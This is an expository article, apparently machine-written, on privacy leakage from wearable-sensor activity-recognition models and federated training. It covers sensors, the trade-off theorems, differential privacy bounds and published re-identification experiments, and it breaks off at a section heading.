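# Privacy leakage from activity-recognition models trained on wearable health data

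## Wearable sensors, activity recognition and federated training

Smartwatches, fitness bands and phones contain sensors that record their wearer's movement, and often the pulse, many times a second. In human activity recognition (HAR), a machine-learning model uses these readings to identify what the wearer is doing, such as walking, cycling or sitting. This raises privacy concerns because the readings contain much more information than the type of activity. Some of this information can reach other people through the data themselves, the models that companies and researchers train on them, and the messages that devices send during training.

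A watch that recognises walking also records how its wearer walks. In *Unlocking health insights*, Farjadian and Poh (2026) describe a Google model that uses a Pixel Watch's motion signal and the wearer's height to estimate walking speed, the step length of each foot, each foot's time on the ground and in the air, and the share of the stride with both feet down. They checked the estimates against a laboratory walkway in 246 people, over about 70,000 stretches of walking. The correlation was above 0.80 for most measures, but the estimate of the share of the stride with both feet down was less reliable.

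It can be a short step from recognising an activity to measuring how a person performs it. Researchers first built ElderNet, a model for wrist recordings, to detect bouts of walking, and then extended it to measure gait. *Continuous Assessment of Daily-Living Gait Using Self-Supervised Learning of Wrist-Worn Accelerometer Data* reports that the model's error for walking speed was 8.82 centimetres per second in a group of patients with gait impairments. Gait can also be measured long after the data were recorded. *Development and large-scale validation of the Watch Walk wrist-worn digital gait biomarkers* (2022) applied new algorithms to week-long recordings of 78,822 people already held in UK Biobank, a large British health research collection.

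### What the sensors measure

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes. It also registers gravity, so its readings reveal the angle of the wrist even when the watch is still. A gyroscope measures how fast the device is turning about the same axes. Manufacturers usually package the two together, sometimes with a magnetometer, as an inertial measurement unit. Farjadian, Pathak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Smartwatch-Based Walking Metrics Estimation* that sensors on the wrist detect leg movement only indirectly, through the swing of the arm.

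The optical pulse sensor on the back of a watch uses photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels, and the blood absorbs more of the light, so the signal rises and falls with the pulse. Software uses this signal to calculate heart rate and the time between beats. *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026) lists cardiovascular function, physical activity, mobility, sleep and daily rhythms among the things that pulse, heart and motion data reflect.

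### From a sensor stream to an activity

*Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 229 papers, describes the usual pipeline. The Pixel Watch, for example, takes 50 readings a second from three accelerometer axes and three gyroscope axes. Software filters out noise, puts the channels on a common scale, and cuts the stream into windows, short slices that the model treats as single examples. Farjadian and Poh used five-second windows, so each window is a table of 250 rows and 6 columns. In the survey's notation, the window is a matrix $X$ with $T$ rows and $D$ columns, and the recognition model is a function $f$ that maps $X$ to one label $y$ from a fixed set of activities.

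Early systems computed a few summary features from each window, such as its mean, variance and dominant frequencies, and passed them to a simple classifier. A neural network instead takes the window more or less whole and passes it through layers of weighted sums, whose weights training has adjusted until the answers match labelled examples. The last layer produces one score $z_c$ for each activity $c$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

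$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores are 4 for walking, 2 for climbing stairs and 0 for sitting, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and the watch displays "walking".

A window of sensor data retains much of the information about a person that its activity label discards. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices*, plotted back-sensor signals from two people walking, taken from a public dataset, and the traces look quite different. Researchers have mostly treated such differences as an accuracy problem, since a model that fits one group of people, devices or sensor positions can do badly on another. Cai and colleagues cite a drop of 42.4% in recognition accuracy under shifts of this kind. They describe individual movement style as "entangled" information irrelevant to the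 task, but it is relevant to anyone trying to identify the wearer.

Labelling sensor data takes a lot of work because somebody has to note what each wearer was doing, but unlabelled recordings are plentiful. Developers therefore pretrain an encoder, a network that learns from unlabelled data to turn a window of sensor readings into a list of numbers that later models can reuse. During training, the network might fill in a stretch that the researchers have hidden, predict what comes next, or give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same window. Developers then attach a small "head" to the encoder for each task. In *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) assembled 18.2 million hours of motion data from more than 115,000 people and compared ten such training methods on activity recognition, on detecting freezing of gait (brief halts in walking, typical of Parkinson's disease)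 and on disease prediction. Pretraining usually helped, though unevenly. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the best score on one activity dataset rose from 72.9 to 92.1, while on another a network trained from scratch did slightly better. Some encoders summarise far more than a few seconds of data. The one in *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) learned from 40 million person-hours of Fitbit data, takes in a whole day from five sensors at a time, and condenses all of a participant's days into a single list of 384 numbers. A company can store or pass on such a list as well as the original recordings, and because the list can be useful for tasks nobody chose in advance, it is hard to say what information it contains.

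### How federated learning works

Training on data from many people ordinarily means collecting the data in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed an alternative at Google and named it federated learning. Each participating device, or client, keeps its data, and a central server coordinates rounds of training:

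1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on the data stored on its own device.
3. Each client sends the server an update, meaning either gradients or the new weights of its model.
4. The server averages the updates into a new shared model.
5. The next round starts from that model, and the process goes on for a fixed number of rounds or until the model is good enough.

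A gradient lists, for each weight in the model, how quickly the model's error on some examples would grow if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, replacing $w$ with $w - \eta g$, where $w$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient. The client computes $g$ from its own windows. Privacy concerns about updates arise because different windows generally give different gradients.

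For the averaging, let $S_t$ be the set of clients in round $t$, $n_k$ the number of examples that client $k$ holds, $n$ the total across those clients, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ the weights that client $k$ sends back. The new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

With two clients, one holding 900 windows and the other 100, the first client's weights count for nine tenths of the result. (Chen and colleagues use a plain average instead, with every client counting equally.)

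After a single training step, sending the new weights reveals as much as sending the gradient. The server already has the old weights $w_t$ and normally sets the step size $\eta$, so it can subtract the new weights from the old and divide by $\eta$ to get the exact gradient. In federated averaging, which is more common, each client takes many steps before reporting. The difference between the old and new weights then adds up gradients from several batches, each computed at slightly different weights, so an observer has a harder time separating them.

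McMahan and colleagues did not offer this as complete protection. They argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less, but how much less depends on the model. Their example was a simple language model that only counts words, where the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, states that the basic method comes with no formal guarantee of privacy. Designers who want one have to add something such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what a system releases.

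Wearable researchers had good reasons to adopt federated training. Li, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers in *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* and list the main ones. The data are intimate, European and Californian law set consent conditions for transferring them, and high-rate signals cost a lot to transmit and store. Chen and colleagues add that data breaches have made people reluctant to upload anything. Li and colleagues also criticise how often researchers simulate the clients, for instance by dividing recordings from 12 people among four artificial devices. This matters for judging leakage experiments because a real watch generally holds one person's data. An update from an artificial client blends data from several people, which may make leakage about any one of them look smaller or larger than it would be in use.

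The meaning of "federated learning" has begun to change. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system, which trains models for the Android keyboard. Phones upload their encrypted training data to secure server hardware that runs only programs open to outside inspection, and the phones never compute gradients. Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition based on the user's control over the data rather than where the computation happens. The 2019 survey had advised against this arrangement because a failure of the secure hardware would expose raw examples, not just gradients. Work on wearables, including *PULSE* (Campana, Salami and colleagues, 2026), still uses the older meaning, in which raw data stay on the device.

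### Who might learn something, and by what route

The information that leaks depends on who is observing. The 2019 survey classifies observers by what they can see and by whether they follow the training procedure. These observers should be compared with a company that simply collects the data.

| Observer | What it can see | Power over training |
|---|---|---|
| A company holding the raw data | Every reading that the device uploaded | Full |
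| An honest-but-curious server | All updates from clients, in every round | None beyond its normal role: it follows the procedure and studies what arrives |
| A malicious server | The same updates | Can tamper with training, for example by sending clients an altered model |
| Another client | The shared model, in each round it joins | Can tamper through its own updates, if malicious |
| An outsider who can only query the model | The model's answers to inputs of the outsider's choosing | None |

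What each party can see depends on the design. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, the server sees only the sum of many updates. In other designs, another client takes the server's role. In PULSE, for example, a watch sends the head of its model to a nearby watch, which computes a gradient for it on private data and sends the gradient back. An outsider who fully compromises a device holding the finished model can read its weights, whereas an ordinary user sees only its outputs. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), advises organisations to also consider an attacker who watches how the model changes over time.

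The routes by which these observers might learn about a person have standard names:

- Re-identification: linking records without names to the person they came from.
- Attribute inference: predicting a fact about a person, such as age or illness, that nobody collected the data to show.
- Membership inference: judging whether a model's training data included a given person or record.
- Label leakage: recovering from an update which activities a client's training data contained.
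- Gradient inversion: reconstructing training data from the gradients that a client computed on them.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) limits the term "attribute inference" to attacks in which the attacker already has part of a training record and extracts a missing sensitive part. The wider sense suits wearables better, because an observer may have only a sensor stream. Revealing that someone's data was used for training can also be harmful. NIST gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where taking part discloses the diagnosis. A model trained only on Parkinson's patients would raise the same problem.

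### Three meanings of "cannot be removed"

The claim that sensitive behavioural information cannot be removed from data that have left a device has three separate meanings, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Personal style and activity can be entangled in the raw signal itself. The arm swing that shows that someone is walking also shows how they walk, so perhaps no edit can remove the personal information without losing some of the useful information. Some large health studies release only the overall magnitude of acceleration instead of its three axes, partly to reduce privacy risk, but Xu and colleagues found that models do worse on the reduced data. Entangled information may still be separable, and Cai and colleagues describe several methods that train networks to separate personal style from activity.

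Once a company, a research partner or a thief has a copy of the file, the wearer has no technical means of recalling it. An analyst may later apply methods that did not exist when the watch made the recording, as happened with the UK Biobank data. This is true of any digital file, not only movement data. Laws and contracts can require a holder to delete the file, but the wearer may have no way to check that it was deleted.

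Deleting the wearable recordings used to train an activity-recognition model does not undo their effect on its weights. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Federated Learning* (2025), warns that models can retain features and correlations from their training samples, and that both the shared model and the local ones need checking for personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed the legal question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). In a passage quoted in Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, the Board wrote that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". This leaves room for some models to be anonymous, which regulators should decide case by case. Nearly every window of sensor data used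 in training shifts the weights a little, and whether anyone can trace that shift back to a person has to be tested on the model in question.

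## What mathematics says about separating private from useful information

A watch that reports its wearer's activity has to keep some information and should hide the rest. Information theory limits how well any possible filter can do this. The limits depend on how closely the useful and private facts are related in the population, which researchers can only estimate for real wearers.

### Processing adds no information

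Write $S$ for a private fact about the wearer, $X$ for the sensor stream, and $Z$ for whatever a filter or model produces from $X$. The filter may use random numbers, but it learns about $S$ only through $X$. Mutual information, written $I(S;Z)$, measures in bits how much $Z$ reduces an observer's uncertainty about $S$. It is zero when the two are independent. The data-processing inequality is

$$I(S;Z) \le I(S;X)$$

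Summary features, activity labels and the output of a pretrained encoder therefore contain no more information about $S$ than the stream they came from. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) uses the related result that applying the same processing to data from two groups of people cannot make the groups easier to tell apart.

This offers little protection once somebody holds the raw stream. They can run any analysis on $X$ or keep it untouched, so all its information about $S$ remains available. A better model can extract more of that information by using what it learned from other people's recordings, but it adds no new information about the wearer to the stream. The inequality also doesn't account for the effort of extraction, so information that only an enormous model could extract counts the same as information visible in a simple plot.

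### Two facts that usually agree

Suppose a fitness app needs to know whether the wearer walks briskly ($Y$), and the wearer would rather not reveal whether they are under fifty ($S$). Half of all wearers are brisk walkers, half are under fifty, and the two answers agree for 80% of people. If the watch releases $Y$ exactly, an observer who guesses that every brisk walker is under fifty and every slow walker is not will be right 80% of the time, even if the watch removes all other traces of age from the stream.

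The watch could add noise by giving the wrong answer about $Y$ a quarter of the time, at random. The app is then right about $Y$ 75% of the time. The observer's guess about $S$ is right when the report is true and the facts agree, or when the report is false and they disagree:

$$0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.65$$

If the watch flips the answer with probability $q$, accuracy is $1-q$ on $Y$ and $0.8-0.6q$ on $S$. Each percentage point of accuracy above guessing on $Y$ adds 0.6 of a point on $S$. A filter that works from $Y$ alone can therefore reduce accuracy on $S$ to 50% only by releasing output that is independent of $Y$, and so useless to the app.

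A filter on the watch has access to the whole stream, and it can do better if the stream also reveals $S$. Suppose it reports $Y$ truthfully whenever $S$ and $Y$ disagree, and flips the report with probability 3/8 whenever they agree. The watch must infer the wearer's age to apply this rule. Half of the under-fifties then get the report "brisk", and so do half of everyone else, so a single report reveals nothing about age but is still right about walking 70% of the time.

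| What the watch releases | Accuracy on $Y$ | Accuracy on $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Y$ exactly | 100% | 80% |
| $Y$, flipped a quarter of the time | 75% | 65% |
| $Y$, flipped half of the time | 50% | 50% |
| A report that depends on both $Y$ and $S$ | 70% | 50% |

The filter that uses both facts stops protecting them if the watch draws a new random number for every window. Wearers whose facts disagree then produce an unbroken run of identical reports, while everyone else produces a mixture. Over an hour, an observer could tell these patterns apart and work out both facts with near certainty. Drawing the number once and repeating the answer would avoid this, as long as neither fact changes. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is general by constructing release methods that leak nothing when run once but give no meaningful privacy when run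 even twice.

### Published trade-off theorems

Zhao and Gordon's main theorem shows that 70% is the best possible accuracy on $Y$ in this example if the report is to reveal nothing about $S$. They wrote it about fairness between groups, but the mathematics is the same. Let $Y$ and $S$ be yes/no facts, and let a predictor of $Y$, built on any processing of the data, give answers that are independent of $S$. Write $\mathrm{Err}_0$ and $\mathrm{Err}_1$ for its error rates among people with $S=0$ and $S=1$. Then

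$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \ge \left|\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=0) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid S=1)\right|$$

Because the predictions are independent of $S$, the predictor predicts "yes" equally often in both groups. Within a group, its error rate is at least the difference between how often it predicts "yes" and how often "yes" is true. The true shares of brisk walkers are 80% and 20%, so the two error rates add up to at least 60%. With groups of equal size, the average error rate is at least 30%.

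The theorem adds the groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. If $S$ is a disease that one wearer in a hundred has, a filter could hide it while barely reducing overall accuracy, by placing nearly all the errors on the patients. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this imbalance.

Real filters hide facts imperfectly. Many of them use adversarial representation learning, in which one network learns features that are useful for predicting $Y$ while a second network tries to recover $S$ from them, and training penalises the first whenever the second succeeds. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove a limit for this case. Let $a$ be the attacker's advantage, meaning the largest difference between the two groups in how often any attacker answers "yes". Let $d$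 be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the groups' distributions of $Y$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. If $a \le d^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d - \sqrt{a}\right)^2$$

Driving $a$ towards zero raises the minimum error on the useful task. This bound also covers partial hiding, but it is looser as a result. In the walking example with perfect hiding, it gives a minimum combined error of only 0.14, compared with 0.6 from Zhao and Gordon's theorem. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees nothing about the person except the filter's output.

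A different way to state the problem is the privacy funnel, which Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, introduced. It asks for the smallest possible leak about $S$ among all releases that keep at least $t$ bits about $Y$:

$$\min_{Z} \; I(S;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(Y;Z) \ge t$$

Here the filter sees only $Y$. Releasing $Y$ exactly gives the app one bit and leaks 0.28 bits about age. Flipping a quarter of the answers keeps 0.19 bits about $Y$ and leaks 0.07 about age. Sending the true $Y$ 19% of the time and nothing otherwise also keeps 0.19 bits, but leaks only 0.05. So leakage depends on the kind of noise as well as the amount. Finding the best release is hard in general, and Makhdoumi and colleagues offer an algorithm that is only locally optimal.

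The funnel sometimes allows a useful release with no leak, which *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls perfect privacy. For example, if $Y$ also recorded which wrist the watch was on, and that had nothing to do with age, the filter could release that detail and reveal nothing about $S$.

How much hiding is enough depends on what the observer already knows. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) consider features that hide age group, $S$, both from observers who know a person's walking pace, $Y$, and from those who don't. If brisk walking is more common in one age group than in the other, such features carry no information about $Y$. The paper also proves a limit for a yes/no report that hides $S$ only partially. Within one age group, the report's useful signal is the rate of "brisk" reports among brisk walkers minus the rate among slow walkers. This signal, multiplied by the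 difference between the age groups' shares of brisk walkers (here 0.6), cannot exceed the sum of two leaks: the difference between the age groups' overall rates of "brisk" reports, and the largest such difference among people who walk at the same pace.

Both noisy filters in the example reach this limit exactly. Flipping $Y$ a quarter of the time gives a signal of 0.5 in each age group and an overall leak of 0.3, with no leak among people who walk alike. The filter that uses both facts gives a signal of 0.625 in each age group and no overall leak, but a leak of 0.375 among people who walk alike. Anyone who has seen the wearer walk can exploit this leak, because if the report is false, the two facts must agree, and the observer then knows the wearer's age group for certain.

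### Facts that nobody has listed

These theorems require some error only when the private fact $S$ is related to the useful fact $Y$. If the two are independent, the base rates are equal and the required error is zero. The simplest filter, which releases only $Y$, then hides $S$ completely, provided that the recogniser's mistakes are also independent of $S$. So the theorems do not prove that movement data must always identify the wearer, or that no filter can remove a trait unrelated to the activity.

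A designer who wants to release more than the label $Y$ has to decide which facts to hide. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, examine whether a network can learn features $Z$ that contain only what the task requires. Anyone who learns $Y$ also learns whatever follows from it, so their definition of least privilege limits what $Z$ adds for an observer who already knows $Y$. For every attribute of the person, seeing $Z$ may multiply this observer's chance of guessing it correctly by at most $2^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets the cap.

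Under the theorem, features that respect the cap cannot multiply the accuracy of guessing $Y$ by more than $2^\gamma$. If a watch's features raise accuracy on a balanced label from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5, they must also help the observer guess some attribute by about as large a factor. The proof does not show that this attribute is sensitive. It could be an odd combination of readings that no insurer or employer would care about.

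The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible data values and labels, and that no reading makes its label certain. Stadler and colleagues defend the second assumption for subjective labels, such as whether a face is smiling. That assumption fits a window in which the wearer is getting up from a chair better than it fits a window of steady running. If the label is a fixed function of the readings, a device can avoid all extra leakage by sending only the label.

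Stadler and colleagues also tested the result on photographs of faces, using 12 attributes such as smiling and pale skin. When they trained a network to hide the attribute that leaked most, they could always find another that leaked more than their definition allows. The same trade-off appeared in tables of personal data and in the gradients that clients send during shared training. They did not test movement data. Warning users properly would require a list of every attribute that might leak, which they consider infeasible. A company cannot check its filter for a disease that researchers have not yet linked to gait, even if it checks for age, sex and known illnesses.

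### Differential privacy and membership inference

Differential privacy avoids the need for a list. It limits how much any single record can affect a release, whatever the record contains. In the form that Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, give, a randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

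$$\Pr[M(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in E] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from noise that the algorithm adds, not from assumptions about the data. At $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0$, the record has no effect on the output. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where the bound $e^{\varepsilon}$ does not hold, and developers often set it below one divided by the number of records.

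A limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose that $D$ contains a certain record and $D'$ does not. An observer studies the trained model and says "member" if it falls in some set $E$. The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance of this answer when the record was used, $\Pr[M(D)\in E]$. The false positive rate (FPR) is the chance of it when the record was not used, $\Pr[M(D')\in E]$. Putting these names into the definition gives

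$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

This holds for every test, with any amount of computing power, even if the attacker knows the training algorithm and every other record. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) describes such an attacker. Real attackers usually know less and may do worse.

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ near zero, an observer who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members (the false positive rate) can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members (the true positive rate). With $\varepsilon=8$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the formula gives a limit far above 100%, which rules out nothing. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit of 99.97%, which rules out almost nothing.

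A large epsilon does not prove that an attack exists. Gomez and colleagues examined an image classifier trained with $\varepsilon=8$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. At a false positive rate of 10%, these values alone would allow a true positive rate of up to 99.95%, but exact analysis of the noise lowers the limit to 61%. At a false positive rate of 1%, their more precise measure, which compares the attacker's task with telling apart two overlapping bell curves, gives about 22%. They recommend that developers report this measure.

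*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that bounds of the same form as those for membership inference also apply to re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction of records. In these bounds, the attacker's chance of success before seeing the release replaces the false positive rate.

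All this concerns how a person's own record affects the release. A model may learn that a certain gait accompanies Parkinson's disease, and a company can then apply the model to a wearer whose data was not used in training. Differentially private training does not prevent this, nor does it protect the raw data that a wearer uploads to get a classification.

### One window or one person

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) distinguishes event-level privacy, which hides a single action, from user-level privacy, which hides a person's entire history. For a watch, the event might be one window of sensor data, so developers can report a very small epsilon for each window while guaranteeing the wearer very little privacy overall.

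An hour of one-second windows with 50% overlap contains about 7,200 windows, because a new one starts every half second. We can compare training data with and without that hour by replacing the windows one at a time. Each replacement can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so by the basic group rule, $k$ replacements can change it by up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If epsilon is 0.01 per window, the bound for the hour is $7{,}200 \times 0.01 = 72$. This is too loose to be useful, since $e^{72}$ is about $2\times10^{31}$. An epsilon of 1 for the hour would require about 0.00014 per window.

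The allowance $\delta$ grows too. Under the formula in *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023), it would have to start below about $10^{-33}$ per window for the guarantee to be meaningful over the hour. Developers usually keep $\delta$ fixed instead, which makes epsilon rise faster than the number of records. In a calculation for federated learning, *ULDP-FL* (2023) shows an epsilon of 2.85 per record growing to about 2,100 for a group of 32 records, compared with about 91 if epsilon were simply multiplied by 32.

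When a privacy guarantee is set per action, the people who wear their watches most get the weakest overall protection. In an example from *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), an epsilon of 0.001 per action gives someone with 1,000 actions slightly less than a user-level epsilon of 1, and someone with 3,000 actions closer to 3.

The figure of 72 is an upper bound on the loss of privacy, and *DPolicy* (2025) notes that the real loss may be much lower. But *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that the exact form of the group rule cannot in general be improved, so a developer who wants a lower figure has to analyse the particular algorithm. Developers can also protect each person directly by limiting that person's total influence on the model and adding enough noise to mask it. This reduces accuracy, and trials have measured by how much.

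Even the guarantee for a single window is weaker than it sounds. If someone was walking just before and just after a given second, they were almost certainly walking during it, so removing that window hides very little. Bai and colleagues make this point about correlated records generally. Membership tests in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) performed significantly better when training records depended on one another. The inequality for one changed record still holds when records are dependent, but it no longer describes what an observer can learn.

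Bai and colleagues address this problem with a model of how activities follow one another. Their method counts in full the $b$ windows in and around a given moment, then adds a term $a(b)$ for what more distant windows reveal, which gives a bound of $a(b) + b\varepsilon$. If a moment has almost no influence beyond the 100 windows counted, an epsilon of 0.01 gives a bound just above 1. They used the method to publish the three most common activities in each age group from Capture-24, a set of day-long activity records from 151 people. It was at least as accurate as an earlier method of the same kind. However, it protects what the wearer was doing at one moment, not the whole hour, and the guarantee weakens if the model of activities is wrong.

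### From theorems to real devices

Applying the trade-off theorems to a watch requires knowing how $S$, $Y$ and $X$ vary together. One five-second window from the Pixel Watch contains 1,500 numbers, and nobody knows their joint distribution with age or illness. Researchers instead train attacking models on samples. If a model guesses $S$ correctly 80% of the time on new people like those in the sample, the data leak at least enough to allow that accuracy, though a stronger model might succeed where a weaker one fails.

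Even formal guarantees can have this weakness. Zhao and colleagues prove a minimum error for any attacker, which depends on how uncertain $S$ remains after the release. In their experiments, they had to estimate that uncertainty using the best attacker found in training. A better attacker would have given a lower estimate, so theirs can make a filter look safer than it is.

Differential privacy needs no such estimate, because its guarantee comes from the noise and holds for any data. An engineer can calculate the guarantee before collecting any data. Differential privacy still requires correct software and a sensible choice of what to protect, and it cannot help with raw recordings that a company already holds. For those, the data-processing inequality shows only that an observer can learn no more than $X$ contains, and finding out how much $X$ contains requires experiments on real people's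 recordings.

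## Experiments that identify people from their movement data

A re-identification experiment needs two sets of recordings from the same people. Researchers keep the identities on one set, remove them from the other, and count how often a program matches an unidentified recording to the right person. The score means little without the number of candidates, because random guessing is right about 7% of the time among 15 people but only 0.02% among 5,000.

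### A national survey with the names removed

In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested reidentification on data from 14,451 people in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government health survey. Between 2003 and 2006, participants wore an accelerometer on the right hip during waking hours for seven days. The public files give one intensity figure per minute, under a record number instead of a name. Na and colleagues summed these figures into 20-minute totals, which reduces a day to 72 numbers and hides individual steps.

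They trained a program on each person's totals for Monday to Wednesday, labelled with the record number. The program then had to pick the right record number for the totals from Thursday and Friday of the same week. Adults and children went into separate pools, as did the two rounds of the survey, so each pool held between 2,427 and 4,765 people. The better of two methods was right for 94.9% and 93.8% of adults, and for 87.4% and 85.5% of children. (The paper's abstract gives about 80% for children, which is lower than either result.)

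Movement did only part of the work. The program also received six facts about each person: age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. These came from the survey's own records, so they agreed perfectly between the two halves of the week. The results for 2003–2004 show how much each ingredient contributed:

| What the program received | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
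| Six demographic facts only | 81.2% | 61.6% |
| 20-minute activity totals only | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Both | 94.9% | 87.4% |

Few people in a pool of this size share all six facts, so the program usually needed the activity totals only to choose among a handful of candidates. When it had only age and sex along with the activity data, its accuracy for adults fell to 32.0%. Movement data alone still gave 5.9% accuracy, or about 280 correct matches among 4,720 adults, where guessing would produce one.

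Replacing 20-minute totals with daily totals hid most of what the movement data revealed, reducing accuracy with activity data alone from 5.9% to 0.2%. Na and colleagues concluded that aggregating over time gives little protection, because accuracy with demographic facts included fell only from 94.9% to 87.0%. But the demographic facts kept that combined score high.

The experiment linked records between two halves of one dataset, which came from the same people, the same type of device and the same week. Nobody learned a participant's name. Na and colleagues describe how such a match could become harmful. A health-care organisation could share nameless medical and activity records with an employer that already holds names, demographic details and activity data from a workplace wellness programme. Matching the two sets would attach names to medical records. They argue that the mathematics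 is the same whether the label is a name or a record number. The data would be messier, though, because the employer's recordings might come from another device and another month.

### Why walking and daily rhythm are distinctive

How someone walks depends on leg length, weight, strength, old injuries and habit. The movement repeats roughly every second, so a few minutes of walking give a program many examples of the same pattern.

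Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, turned this pattern into a "fingerprint". They used later rounds of the survey, in which an accelerometer on each participant's non-dominant wrist took 80 readings a second. For each second of walking, they plotted every reading against the one 0.15 seconds earlier. The shape the points form depends on how sharply the wrist speeds up and slows down. They divided the plot into 144 squares and counted the points in each. Repeating this for delays of 0.30 and 0.45 seconds gave 432 numbers for each second of walking.

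A check within the study confirmed that walking carried the identifying information. One version of the method picked the right person out of 13,367 in 34% of cases when given three minutes of walking per person, but in only 0.13% when given three minutes drawn from random moments of the week. The method uses only the overall magnitude of acceleration, so releasing magnitude alone, as some health studies do, does not remove a person's walking pattern.

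A person's daily rhythm can also identify them. The 20-minute totals don't record individual strides, but they show when someone gets up, goes out and sits down. Na and colleagues suspected that their program was matching daily cycles because all the times were in local time, but they could not test this.

Step counts combine rhythm with walking pace. *You Are How You Walk* (Surma, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) used counts for every 15 seconds from 997 residents of a German city, who wore a thigh sensor for seven days. A program judged whether two different days belonged to the same person. Its best AUC was 0.78, meaning that a same-person pair looked more alike than a different-person pair 78% of the time. In the full group, about 220 strangers on average would still resemble the target more than the target's own other day did, so one day of step counts can narrow a list of candidates but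 will seldom identify one person.

### High scores in small groups

*Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies that had identified people from wearable sensors. Of the 57 that reported the share of correct identifications, 53 reported between 86% and 100%. Studies that stated how much data they needed gave figures between 1 and 300 seconds. One study identified each of 30 people without error from 10 seconds of wrist movement. Another identified 51 people with 96% accuracy from 50 seconds of toothbrushing.

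These groups were small, with between 3 and 73 participants in 68 of the studies and 421 in the largest. The review included only studies that demonstrated identification, so it cannot show how often attempts fail. Chikwetu and colleagues looked for publication bias and found none, but excluding failures would produce high scores even without it.

Later experiments also reported high accuracy on small groups. In *Activity-Free User Identification Using Wearables Based on Vision Techniques*, Sanchez Guinea, Heinrich and Mühlhäuser (2022) identified 23 people from wrist movement during their ordinary routines with 94.85% accuracy. In *Slice it up*, Lange, Christen and colleagues (2023) reached 100% using movement, pulse, skin temperature and sweat signals from a wristband. That test involved 15 people with 36 minutes of data each. The attacker's sample came from the same recording as the data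 it was matched against, so the same sitting, strap position and mood could all have helped the match. Lange and colleagues also tried pools of up to 10,000, but the extra people were synthetic, generated by a model trained on the original 15. Tests on these pools can show that the attack takes about two minutes, but not how much thousands of real people differ.

In *WristPrint*, Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues (2021) collected wrist movement data from 353 people over ten weeks of daily life. They estimated that someone who shares a full day of data has an average re-identification risk of 96%. The risk rose with the intensity of the activity.

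### Pulse signals and encoder outputs

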